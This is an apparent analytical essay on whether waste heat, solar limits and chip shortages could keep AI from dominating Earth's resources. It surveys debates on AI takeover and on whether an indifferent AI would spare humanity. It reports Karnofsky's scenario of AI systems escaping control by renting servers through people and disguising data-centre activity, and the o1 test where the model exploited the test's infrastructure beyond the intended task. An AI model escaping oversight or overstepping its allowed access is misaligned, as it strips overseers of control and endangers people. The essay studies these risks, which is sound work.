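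A second method gives nearly the same answer. Spread over Earth's surface, 1,200 TW comes to 2.4 watts per square metre. According to *Figure 7.20* from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, outgoing radiation increases by 3.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Dividing 2.4 by 3.2 gives 0.75 degrees of warming.

Both results leave out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, the physicists Balbi and Lingam (2024) put the present greenhouse effect of human emissions at 2.7 watts per square metre, so heat at the 1% level would have nearly as strong a warming influence as those emissions have now. Waste heat today is 0.04 watts per square metre.

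Balbi and Lingam also collect warming thresholds from other research. Rapid warming of about 6 degrees might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide. At 12 degrees, heat stress could leave large regions uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At around 42 degrees, the planet could begin to lose its oceans. The next table gives the added heat needed to reach each threshold, calculated with the fourth-power rule. The last column shows how long data centres would take to produce that heat if they grew at 15% a year from their 2024 level and ran entirely on sources that add heat.

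| Warming before feedbacks | Added heat | Multiple of present world energy use | Years for data centres at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 degrees | 1,200 TW | 60 | 68 |
| 6 degrees | 10,500 TW | 520 | 82 |
| 12 degrees | 22,000 TW | 1,100 | 87 |
| 42 degrees | 88,000 TW | 4,400 | 96 |
| 85 degrees (boiling) | 221,000 TW | 11,000 | 102 |

The first row is close to the original 67 years by coincidence. Nachtrieb and Smith start from too much energy and stop at too high a temperature, and these choices nearly cancel out. At this growth rate, the planet would go from mild extra warming to boiling in 34 years, which would leave little time to react.

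Growth at ordinary rates has the same result, but more slowly. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) calculates that if world energy use grew by 2% a year, waste heat would warm Earth by 12 degrees by 2370. At 7% a year, Earth would warm by that much by about 2120.

These simple models treat the whole planet as a single point. Balbi and Lingam tested theirs against detailed climate simulations for the United States and western Europe in 2100 and got 0.36 degrees of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. The real limits may therefore be somewhat lower.

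### Which energy sources add heat

The heat limit applies fully to only some energy sources. Uranium in rock and deuterium in seawater would keep nearly all their energy if nobody used them, so fission and fusion reactors release heat that Earth would not otherwise have to radiate into space. A fusion reactor would therefore warm the planet even if it emitted no carbon.

Burning fossil fuels also releases stored energy as heat, but the carbon dioxide it emits causes far more warming. *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* finds that the carbon dioxide from a fuel traps more heat within two months than burning the fuel released, and more than 100,000 times as much over its lifetime in the atmosphere. If data centres burn natural gas, their emissions would cause serious damage long before their waste heat did.

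Solar power barely changes the planet's total heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A panel turns part of that sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat in a data centre instead of in a field. Wind and hydroelectric power also draw on energy already moving through the climate.

The exception is bright ground, such as desert, where dark panels absorb light that would have gone back into space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that this adds heat equal to at most 30% of the power collected, but they assume that all the absorbed sunlight becomes usable power, and real panels are less efficient. Suppose the ground reflects 30% of the light, and a panel above it reflects 5% and converts 20% into electricity. For every 100 W of sunlight, the panel delivers 20 W of electricity and the site absorbs an extra 25 W. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity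 would release 60 W to deliver the same 20 W. Solar power on bright ground therefore adds less heat than nuclear power for the same electricity, and on ground as dark as the panel it adds none.

Solar power is limited by area instead. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) argues that if renewable energy keeps expanding, it must eventually compete for space with ecosystems and other economic activities. Collectors in orbit would avoid this competition, but any power they beamed to Earth would add heat, just as a reactor does.

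### Is heat the next bottleneck for AI?

Two papers from 2026 claim that heat will matter much sooner. The first, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, March), says that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the main bottleneck for AI "in the coming decades" will be Earth's capacity to absorb heat, rather than data or capital.

They give no figure for that capacity. If the limit is the 1% level, AI's electricity use would have to grow about 40,000-fold from 0.03 TW to reach it. This would take 26 years if use kept rising by 50% a year, as it did in AI-focused data centres in 2025. It would take almost 50 years at the slower pace the IEA expects for such centres, whose use it projects will triple between 2025 and 2030. AI could therefore reach the limit in the "coming decades", but only if growth that is already exceptional continues for a generation or two and AI runs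 mostly on energy sources that add heat. Meanwhile, the IEA reports shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and the fast memory that AI chips need, and it expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Zhu and Zhu do not want AI development to stop. They describe total heat as today's level, minus the waste AI helps eliminate, plus the heat from AI itself. In freight shipping, for example, they say a little computation could find routes that save a lot of fuel. The IEA's figures give this some support. Known uses of AI could save more than 13 EJ a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely, compared with the 3.4 EJ that all data centres are likely to use in 2030. But such a saving happens only once, and if data centres' energy use grew 15% a year, it would reach 13 EJ by about 2038.

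Zhu and Zhu recommend keeping total heat at or below its present level while AI expands. This would protect the climate but not people's share of energy, because every watt that AI adds would have to come out of some other use. They expect the savings to come from reducing wasteful bureaucracy, bad planning and war, but the limit could also be met by people heating their homes less.

The second paper, from April, is far more alarming. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) puts ecological collapse 6.5 years away. By its figures, the world is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming. Multiplying that gap by the heat needed to warm the climate by one degree gives a remaining allowance of 1.42 × 10^23 joules. Earth is currently gaining 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year, which would use up the allowance in 6.5 years.

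That yearly gain is the difference between the sunlight Earth absorbs and the heat it radiates, and it comes mainly from greenhouse gases. The 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 equals 0.008% of it. The countdown would be the same without AI, and Zhu and Zhu accept that carbon emissions are the main cause and that AI's heat is minor at present. But they suggest that runaway AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. Shortening it to five would require AI to release an average of about 6,500 EJ a year, ten times the world's annual energy use. The IEA projects that all data centres will use about one two-thousandth of that in 2030.

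### Ceilings far above human use

The physical limits are real, and no improvement in chips would remove them. Growth under these limits roughly resembles a chemical reaction that speeds itself up and then runs out of ingredients. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026), by Dolgonosov, an independent researcher in Israel, applies such a model to knowledge. In the model, existing knowledge helps to produce more, so without limits the rate of discovery would become infinite within a finite time. When Dolgonosov adds a term for scarce energy and environmental damage, the rate levels off instead. He suggests moving energy-intensive production off the planet as the radical way to raise that level.

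People's share of resources depends on how much energy is in use when growth stops and who is using it. If data centres' energy use grows at 15% a year and all other use at 2%, as in the earlier comparison of AI and people, data centres overtake everything else in just under half a century, when each uses roughly 50 TW. Total use reaches 1,200 TW some 20 years later, with data centres accounting for about 94% of it. Even if governments strictly enforced the 1% heat limit from then on, AI would already be dominant.

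The limit on solar power would not protect people any better. To collect most of the sunlight that falls on land, AI would have to cover farms and forests, so people would lose their land well before AI reached that limit.

Waste heat is also more dangerous to people than to machines. Twelve degrees of warming could make large regions unlivable for people, while it would mainly make data centres harder and more expensive to cool. An AI system that neither depended on people nor cared about them would have little reason to stop at a temperature chosen for their sake. A heat limit low enough to protect people would therefore need an enforceable rule, and someone would have to decide who cuts back once the world reached the limit.

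A physical limit could keep AI from dominating resources only if it took effect at a few tens of terawatts. The limits on sunlight, heat and deuterium are all much higher. At historical growth rates they are also centuries away, so many people who worry about AI regard them as too distant to matter.

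## The view that limits delay AI dominance without preventing it

People who fear that AI systems will end up with most of the world's resources usually accept that chips and power are short. They think the shortages change only the date. Their argument has four premises:

1. Present shortages restrain how fast AI's use of resources grows, but do not fix the level at which it stops.
2. For every scarce input, someone can build more of it or find a substitute.
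3. Owners can spend whatever AI-run businesses earn on more chips, power plants and robots, so growth pays for further growth.
4. No shortage sets anything aside for people, who have to bid for energy and land like everyone else.

The argument depends most on the claim that every input can be expanded or replaced, which must hold for everything AI cannot do without. A single exception would defeat the argument if that input mattered only to AI and ran out while AI was still small. If reinvestment were weaker than the argument assumes, growth would be slower but would not have to stop. The lack of any resources reserved for people matters most once growth has stopped, because someone must then give up resources.

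### The brain as an existence proof

In *But won’t we run out of data*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI probably won't run out of electrical power. Their main evidence is that the human body supports a general intelligence on about 100 watts. They infer that physics allows a machine to do the same, so developers who cannot get more power can look for ways to use what they have more efficiently. They also point out that chips and algorithms have steadily become more efficient, and that the field has often found new designs when old ones stopped improving. They accept that progress could stall and give humanity some respite before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

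The brain shows that such a machine is possible, but not that anyone can soon build one out of silicon. If someone did, energy would limit AI very little. The 30 GW that AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025 would run 300 million of these machines at 100 watts each, and the world's present energy use would run 200 billion.

### Room to grow

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assess nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year or more. They assume AI that can replace people in nearly all work, and find that fundamental physical limits are "very unlikely" to block such growth this century.

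People use about 0.01% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu think physics would allow 10^40 FLOP of computation a year on Earth. At roughly 10^23 FLOP a year per brain, that is enough for 10^17 virtual workers, or about 12 million for every person alive. Running that many on solar energy would take all the sunlight that reaches Earth and chips about 1,400 times as efficient as those sold through 2025. Even with existing chips, the same sunlight would run about 70 trillion workers.

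Waste heat, which they leave out, leaves less room for growth. As discussed in the previous section, adding 1,200 TW of heat, sixty times present energy use, would be enough to warm the planet noticeably. If energy use grew by 30% a year and the energy came from sources that add heat, use would reach that level in 16 years. In that case, physical limits could end explosive growth quickly, though they would not prevent it from starting.

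Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure about practical shortages of land, energy and capital, which they call only "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They use the history of growth to estimate a rough 40% chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, then lower that estimate after looking at each input. Built-up land, for example, covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so it could expand at most about 67-fold. An economy growing at 30% a year would expand that much in about 16 years.

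Much of that habitable land is farms and forests, however, so AI-driven industry could expand onto it only by taking land that people already depend on. The calculation supports the claims that AI has space to grow and that nothing reserves this space for people.

They think explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. Their doubts concern regulation, bottlenecks and the pace of automation more than physical limits.

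### Whether growth can pay for itself

A simple model in the same paper tests the premise about reinvestment. It assumes no improvement in technology. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on AI workers and other capital, which produce more output. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware matching the brain's computation costs about $15,000, based on Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and the hardware prices of the time. At that cost, the economy has to save only 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country. But they assume the H100 performs about 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, twice the 1,979 trillion listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Using the lower figure roughly doubles the cost and raises the required saving rate to about a third, which some East Asian economies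 have achieved.

If matching a brain takes ten times as much compute as the central estimate, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Cheaper chips would lower the required saving rate, while the cost of robots, which the model leaves out, would raise it. So reinvestment could drive very fast growth, but whether it would at present prices depends on how much compute it takes to match a brain, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

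### How many workers the chips could run

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated how many AI workers might exist soon after the first human-level system. He assumed that a developer would train the system in about 2036 using 10^30 FLOP, and that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP/s to run, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate. The same amount of computation used in training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. Those copies could earn money, rent more hardware and run more copies.

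The result depends on how much computation it takes to train a model. Today's leading models need around 10^26 FLOP, and the same division gives only about 32,000 copies for a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives an estimate in between, in a passage reproduced in *Counting AGIs*. He writes that the resources used for training could run millions of copies, given the chip clusters companies were planning for about 2027.

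Counting the world's chips avoids guessing how many resources training uses. An H100 is rated at 700 watts but needs 1.75 kW with the overheads Epoch AI allows for, so 30 GW could power about 17 million of them. Each is rated at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice the central estimate for a brain, so together they match 34 million brains in raw operations. This is slightly below the 40 million calculated earlier because many of the world's chips are newer than the H100 and do more per watt.

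At full rated speed, the chips sold through 2025 could run 340 million copies at Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP/s per copy. They could already do in about a year all the computation he assigned to a training run in 2036.

In practice, the chips run far below their rated speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents running its models in 2025, and that they delivered around 10^25 FLOP a day. That is 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 12% of the rated speed. At this rate, the 17 million chips provide as much computation as about 4 million brains.

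Comparing raw operations may also be the wrong method. Epoch AI made a second estimate by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. It compared the tokens GPT-5 produced each day with the words a person thinks in a working day, and with the tokens the model needed for software tasks that take people a known time. This gave OpenAI about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same hardware's FLOP/s by the brain's gave about 100,000. The token estimate covers only tasks the model could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

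According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million AI agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models.

These estimates vary widely, but none implies that a hardware shortage would keep AI labour negligible if the software could do people's jobs. They show much less about energy. Running one brain-equivalent for each of the world's 5 billion people of working age, at 750 W each, would take 3.75 TW. That is a little more than the world's current electricity use but under a fifth of its total energy use. AI could therefore do most of the world's work well before it used most of the world's energy.

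### The arithmetic of shares

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Suppose their use grows at a continuous rate of 15% a year and all other use at 3%. The ratio between the two then grows at the difference, 12% a year, and data centres reach half of the total after

t = ln(98.5 / 1.5) / (0.15 − 0.03) = 4.18 / 0.12 = 35 years.

Halving the growth rate to 7.5% more than doubles the wait, because the gap between the two rates falls from 12 points to 4.5.

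| Growth of data centres' use | Years until they use half | Years until they use 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 24 |
| 15% | 35 | 53 |
| 7.5% | 93 | 142 |
| 5% | 209 | 319 |
| 3% | never | never |

Temporary slowdowns have a much smaller effect. If growth fell to 7.5% for ten years and then returned to 15%, data centres would reach half about six years late. If their growth stopped for ten years, they would be delayed by twelve and a half years rather than ten, because other uses would keep growing.

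At 15%, the share is under 5% after ten years, about 14% after twenty, and 36% after thirty. People who wait until the share is large before they act would have little time left.

The calculation assumes that electricity supply keeps up with demand. By the time data centres used half of all electricity, they would need about 78,000 TWh a year, almost three times what the world uses now. Electricity is also only part of energy use, so data centres would take longer to reach half of all energy, as the previous section calculated.

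### Growth that levels off

No quantity grows exponentially forever, so AI's growth might level off before AI dominates resources. Toby Ord works out how growth could level off for AI systems that improve their successors in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He models AI's capability rather than its energy use, but his equations apply to any growing quantity A.

Exponential growth follows the equation

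dA/dt = kA.

Subtracting a term that starts very small and grows faster than A gives

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

This is logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and flattens out at K. Ord allows for faster-than-exponential growth by replacing kA with a steeper function f(A). He then subtracts a damping function g(A), which is close to zero at the start and rises to equal f(A) at some higher level of A, where growth stops.

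A second limit on the speed of AI progress is what Ord calls the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. It might be seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for better training methods and decades for a new kind of chip-making machine. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, and each round improves AI by the same proportion, growth settles into a steady exponential. Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over research, continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

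The delay view is compatible with all of this, because it requires only that the ceiling on AI's power use be higher than human use. Suppose AI's power use starts at 0.03 TW and initially grows 15% a year, while people's use stays at 20 TW. Without a ceiling, AI's use matches people's after 43 years. A ceiling of 200 TW delays this by less than a year, a ceiling of 40 TW by about five years, and a ceiling of 22 TW by 16 years. AI's use stays below people's only if the ceiling is below 20 TW.

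But growth so far cannot rule out a low ceiling. If AI's power use were to level off at 2 TW, a tenth of what people use, damping would by now have reduced the growth rate only from 15% to 14.8%, a change too small for any available statistics to detect. Ord similarly argues that measurements of capability over a limited period cannot establish whether its growth will explode. He lists several ceilings that might come early, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. Evidence for a high ceiling has to come from engineering and physics, and it is stronger for energy than for software.

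### One shortage after another

Several shortages in a row could add up to a long delay, even if each one is temporary. Two inputs to AI chips are already close to a shortage. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips. They can still get more logic chips by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they have to wait for new factories to get more packaging and memory.

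AI companies may face the same change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute starts at 20% of the world total and grows a third faster than that total, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. Continuing to quadruple it every year would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double annually. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and seven doublings would take it past current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this pace could last only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

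This is a serious objection to forecasts of dominance within a decade, but a weaker one to the claim that AI will eventually dominate. Shortages would protect people permanently only if new ones kept appearing and held AI's growth to the rate of everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so even without explosive growth an industry can outpace the rest of the world for decades. Still, shortages that held AI's growth to 5% a year would postpone the halfway point by about two centuries, which for anyone alive today is almost as good as preventing dominance.

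### What people could do with a delay

A delay is worth more if people use it to decide how much energy and land AI should have, spread its ownership more widely, or make it safer. Ord warns that faster AI research would leave society less time to understand AI and respond to it. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if growth never became explosive.

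Rules are also easiest to enforce during a period of scarcity. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that training runs above about 10^27 FLOP need so much equipment that governments could enforce restrictions on them "for some time". As chips and algorithms improve, developers would need less equipment for the same result, and it might eventually be as small as a brain. Governments would then need more and more surveillance to enforce the same limit.

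Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain as a precedent. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Workers, machines and blueprints left anyway, and the government repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They call it "unlikely" that regulation would prevent explosive growth.

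Delay can still be useful. A government that limits data centres while they are large and few could use the time to set up lasting protections, such as public ownership of land or a claim on AI's profits. But shortages also push companies to build more, and unless people act during the delay, it won't change how resources are divided.

### Whose resources they are

AI systems can use more resources without controlling them. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The people who run these companies can still switch the data centres off.

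Karnofsky doubts that the off switch would protect people for long. He expects companies seeking profit to give AI systems more and more responsibility, including control of robots and weapons. AI systems trying to escape human control could then persuade or pay people to rent property and servers for them. They could also make a company's data centre appear to be doing its normal work. Once they had enough resources in places that people could not easily shut down, they could expand.

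He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems would want this and would cooperate with each other. Figures for chips and power can't support that assumption, so the argument from growth alone shows at most that AI could come to use most resources. For AI to control them as well, its aims would have to conflict with people's and its owners would have to fail to stop it.

Human control might not help everyone either, because people who own no shares and have little political influence could lose access to energy and land even if humans could still shut down every data centre.

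## The view that there is enough energy for both

Some people conclude that AI could grow enormously without leaving anyone short of energy, because the Sun produces far more than people use. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and the 20 TW that people use is roughly one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. If AI systems took all but one billionth of that output, the remaining 380,000 TW would be 19,000 times what people use today.

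Supporters of this view accept that AI may end up with nearly all resources, but they think people would still have at least as much as they do now. They give four different reasons: people will own the AI, AI will be busy elsewhere, people will have something to trade, or AI will care about people slightly.

### People as owners

If people own AI systems and stay in control of them, the energy those systems use produces income for people. A government would still have to impose a tax to share it, but a tax too small for the owners to notice could support everyone. One billionth of the Sun's output, shared equally, comes to 47 megawatts per person, compared with the roughly 2,500 watts the average person uses today.

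Owners might also decide to leave the Sun alone. *On Eating the Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that people will eventually dismantle the Sun even if they remain in power. One reader disagreed, arguing that under any roughly democratic government, most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies.

This version makes no assumption about what AI would do if left to itself. It does require people to keep control for as long as AI keeps growing, a requirement the other three versions are meant to avoid.

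### An AI that is busy elsewhere

Some people who want AI developed as fast as possible argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). If an AI built a Dyson swarm, a fleet of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of that light. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of a superintelligence and Earth's sunlight.

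A low price is not a reason to pay. Yudkowsky says that whether Arnault would spend the $77 depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his wealth. Giving at random would not help either, because Arnault would run out of money after 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible things to spend it on.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a smaller figure. Eight billion bodies at 100 watts each need 800 GW, which is 4% of the power people use now and about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. This covers only the energy in people's food, and growing the food takes much more sunlight. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in his essay to argue that the size of the solar system is irrelevant. A small part of Earth's sunlight would be enough to keep people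 alive, but an AI that didn't want them to live would have no reason to spare even that.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI can take energy from both the Sun and Earth's plants and animals, rather than having to choose between them. Earth is worth taking whenever it yields more energy than the AI uses to collect it. The AI could also destroy life on Earth without touching the planet, because Earth would freeze if a swarm of solar collectors blocked its sunlight.

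All this assumes that the AI would try to take all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky considers whether AI systems might seek only a few gigawatts, and answers that companies would go on to build more ambitious ones. In his example, if an OpenAI model went off to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that an AI with modest aims might build an ambitious one to do its work, since that would also achieve those aims.

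His evidence is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found that it could control the software running the test, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. This shows persistence at a task that people had set, but it is weaker evidence about whether an AI would want unlimited energy for itself.

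### What a gap for Earth would involve

The $77 price assumes that the builder lets all of Earth's sunlight through and loses no other light. The gap has to move as Earth orbits the Sun. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so they would keep drifting across the gap unless the builder arranged their paths to avoid it. The book's companion site describes this as possible but not easy.

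A simpler design would leave a permanent ring empty along Earth's path. Earth is about 0.005 degrees wide as seen from the Sun, and a ring of that width would let through one part in 23,000 of the light. On Arnault's scale, that share is about $7 million instead of $77. Collectors well inside Earth's orbit would have to leave a wider ring because of the Sun's own width.

Heat is a bigger problem, because the collectors would eventually radiate nearly all the energy they captured as infrared. Suppose a swarm inside Earth's orbit caught almost all the Sun's light and radiated the heat evenly in every direction. Earth would then receive about as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight. With a gap for the sunlight as well, it would receive twice the present amount. By the same fourth-power rule as for waste heat, the average surface temperature would go from 288 kelvin to

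288 × 2^(1/4) = 342 kelvin,

or nearly 70 °C. The builder would have to aim the infrared away from Earth, as the companion site also points out.

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that a structure of solar panels around the Sun would have to lie beyond Earth's orbit for the panels to stay cool enough to work well and for life on Earth to continue. Peters proposes a compromise, a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon, and would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity while warming Earth by less than 3 degrees. Large complete spheres would warm Earth by 140 degrees, according to Mark Thompson's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

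The compromise would give AI almost 800 billion times as much power as people use now, so physics allows for both. But it gives up most of the power a complete sphere could supply. An AI would lose little energy by sparing Earth if it could direct its waste heat, but would otherwise have to give up a large share.

### People as trading partners

People might try to pay for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a single Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from it, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

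To outbid AI for all of Earth's sunlight, each person would have to match the output of about 5,800 machine workers. Earth receives 22 megawatts of sunlight per person. If panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, it could run about 5,800 brain-equivalents at the 750 watts calculated earlier from Carlsmith's central estimate. To outbid AI for only the energy that people use today, each person would have to match the output of about three machine workers.

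Comparative advantage does not close this gap, because it does not guarantee people enough pay to live on. Yudkowsky adds that it does not make trading with people more profitable than taking their land. Europeans in the Americas often valued the land more than the trade.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter gave a different argument for peaceful trade. People fight back when someone tries to kill them, legal systems punish killing, and other AI systems would be wary of an AI known for killing. The materials in human bodies are also easy to find elsewhere. A rational AI might therefore compromise with people even if their labour is worth little, because it would lose more than it gained by using force.

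Another commenter replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could use tiny machines or an engineered virus to kill everyone within days, before anyone could respond. The defender of trade expected such technology to arrive gradually and spread widely, giving people time to develop defences. If so, people's bargaining power would come from their ability to make trouble and would last only as long as their defences kept up.

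### An AI that cares slightly

Arnault is an awkward example for Yudkowsky's argument because he has given some of his fortune to other people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, which is 0.06% of $170 billion. That share is more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth.

Yudkowsky had already said he was not accusing Arnault of never doing good. His defenders added that Arnault picks his own causes and has no particular reason to choose any one stranger. But AI would face only one humanity, not billions of similar applicants, and people would be asking to keep something they already had. In reply, one critic, writing as an imagined future model called GPT-100, asked why it should give humans an Earth when thousands of earlier AI models have claims too.

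Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quantified the case for slight concern in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature, helping strangers, and honouring gods that many of them doubt exist. Almost any preference about people would outweigh such a small gain. Christiano also thinks that training tends to produce messy preferences, so he sees no basis for confidence that an AI would not care about people at all.

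The argument applies equally to dislike. An AI that very slightly preferred a world without people would remove them, because it would gain almost nothing by keeping them.

Slight concern also has to lead the AI to spend something, and this depends on how it combines its goals. Suppose it gives people's welfare a weight w and everything else a weight 1 − w. Let h be the share of resources it spends on people and x the share it spends on other things. One possible form of its preferences is

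w × ln(h) + (1 − w) × ln(x).

Here each extra unit matters less the more a goal already has, and the AI does best by setting h equal to w. A weight of one billionth gives people a billionth of everything, which could be plenty. Another possible form is

w × h + (1 − w) × x.

Here extra units never lose value, so the AI spends everything on the goal with the larger weight. If w is below a half, people get nothing. The companion site seems to assume something close to this, since it says an AI would spare the 800 GW only if it cared more about the result than about anything else it could do with that power. Christiano's argument depends on preferences more like the first form, which resemble those of people who divide their money among many causes. Nobody knows which form an advanced AI's preferences would take.

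Soares replied that his post was about an AI with no concern for people at all, and that he was not trying to settle how likely such an AI was. But he also wrote in the post that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human aims.

He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but it might then build an improved imitation and let the originals die. He suggested that people who preserve nature might do something similar if they redesigned it to prevent wild animals from suffering. Other commenters worried that an AI that cared about people in the wrong way could leave them in conditions worse than death.

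Soares had also argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival, so an AI would be safer without them. Carl Shulman, who agreed with almost all of Christiano's comment, answered that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with the energy in people's food. Soares did not rule out a small human future, perhaps in a zoo or inside a computer made from an asteroid, but he considered it minor compared with the loss of the rest of the universe. Shulman replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed.

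### The price of going slowly

A Dyson swarm would come late in AI's expansion. The companion site points out that AI starts on Earth, where it could use the planet's matter to build space probes and the oceans as coolant. Boiling the oceans would absorb as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in more than 600 years, so an AI that used them could temporarily produce far more heat than Earth can radiate away. An AI that spared the oceans would have to grow more slowly until industry could move into space. The site argues that this delay would put some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them away.

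Christiano also considered climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, and he regarded the loss as tiny.

Whether the loss from a delay is tiny depends on how patient the AI is. If it values every future year equally over the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, it loses one part in 60 billion of the total value by waiting a month. If it values resources 1% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about one part in 1,200. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt warns that very slight concern for humans would not be enough to spare them if the AI lost much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of only 0.0012% a year reaches that level. Greenblatt adds that impatient AI systems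 would be less likely to attempt a takeover, partly because they would care less about long-term rewards.

The table puts these costs on Arnault's scale. Uploads are computer copies of people's brains, and the cost of keeping them is Greenblatt's estimate.

| What the AI gives up | Share of its resources | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 800 GW for people's bodies | 2 × 10^-15 | less than a tenth of a cent |
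| Keeping people only as uploads | about 10^-12 | $0.17 |
| One month, if it values all years equally | 1.7 × 10^-11 | $3 |
| Earth's sunlight, through a moving gap | 4.5 × 10^-10 | $77 |
| Earth's sunlight, through a permanent ring | at least 4.3 × 10^-5 | $7 million |
| One month, at a 1% yearly discount | 8.3 × 10^-4 | $140 million |
| One year, at a 1% yearly discount | about 0.01 | $1.7 billion |

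An AI that cared only slightly about humans might protect only what takes few resources to protect. Greenblatt describes one that keeps people alive in a shelter but destroys the oceans and all other life. He still expects preserving Earth itself to take less than a billionth of the AI's resources in most cases.

Competition between AI systems would make each one give up much more to protect Earth. If two rivals of equal size both double every month and one pauses for a month to protect Earth, it ends up half the size of the other, and its share of their combined resources falls from a half to a third. Christiano considered conflict of this kind the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. He estimated about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people.

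In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin doubts that people would die merely as a by-product of industrial growth, because they would see it coming and fight unless AI had disempowered everyone almost at once. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Christiano had likewise warned that an AI not yet strong enough to ignore people might find killing most of them the easiest way to win.

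## How fast power and chips are being added, and what holds them back

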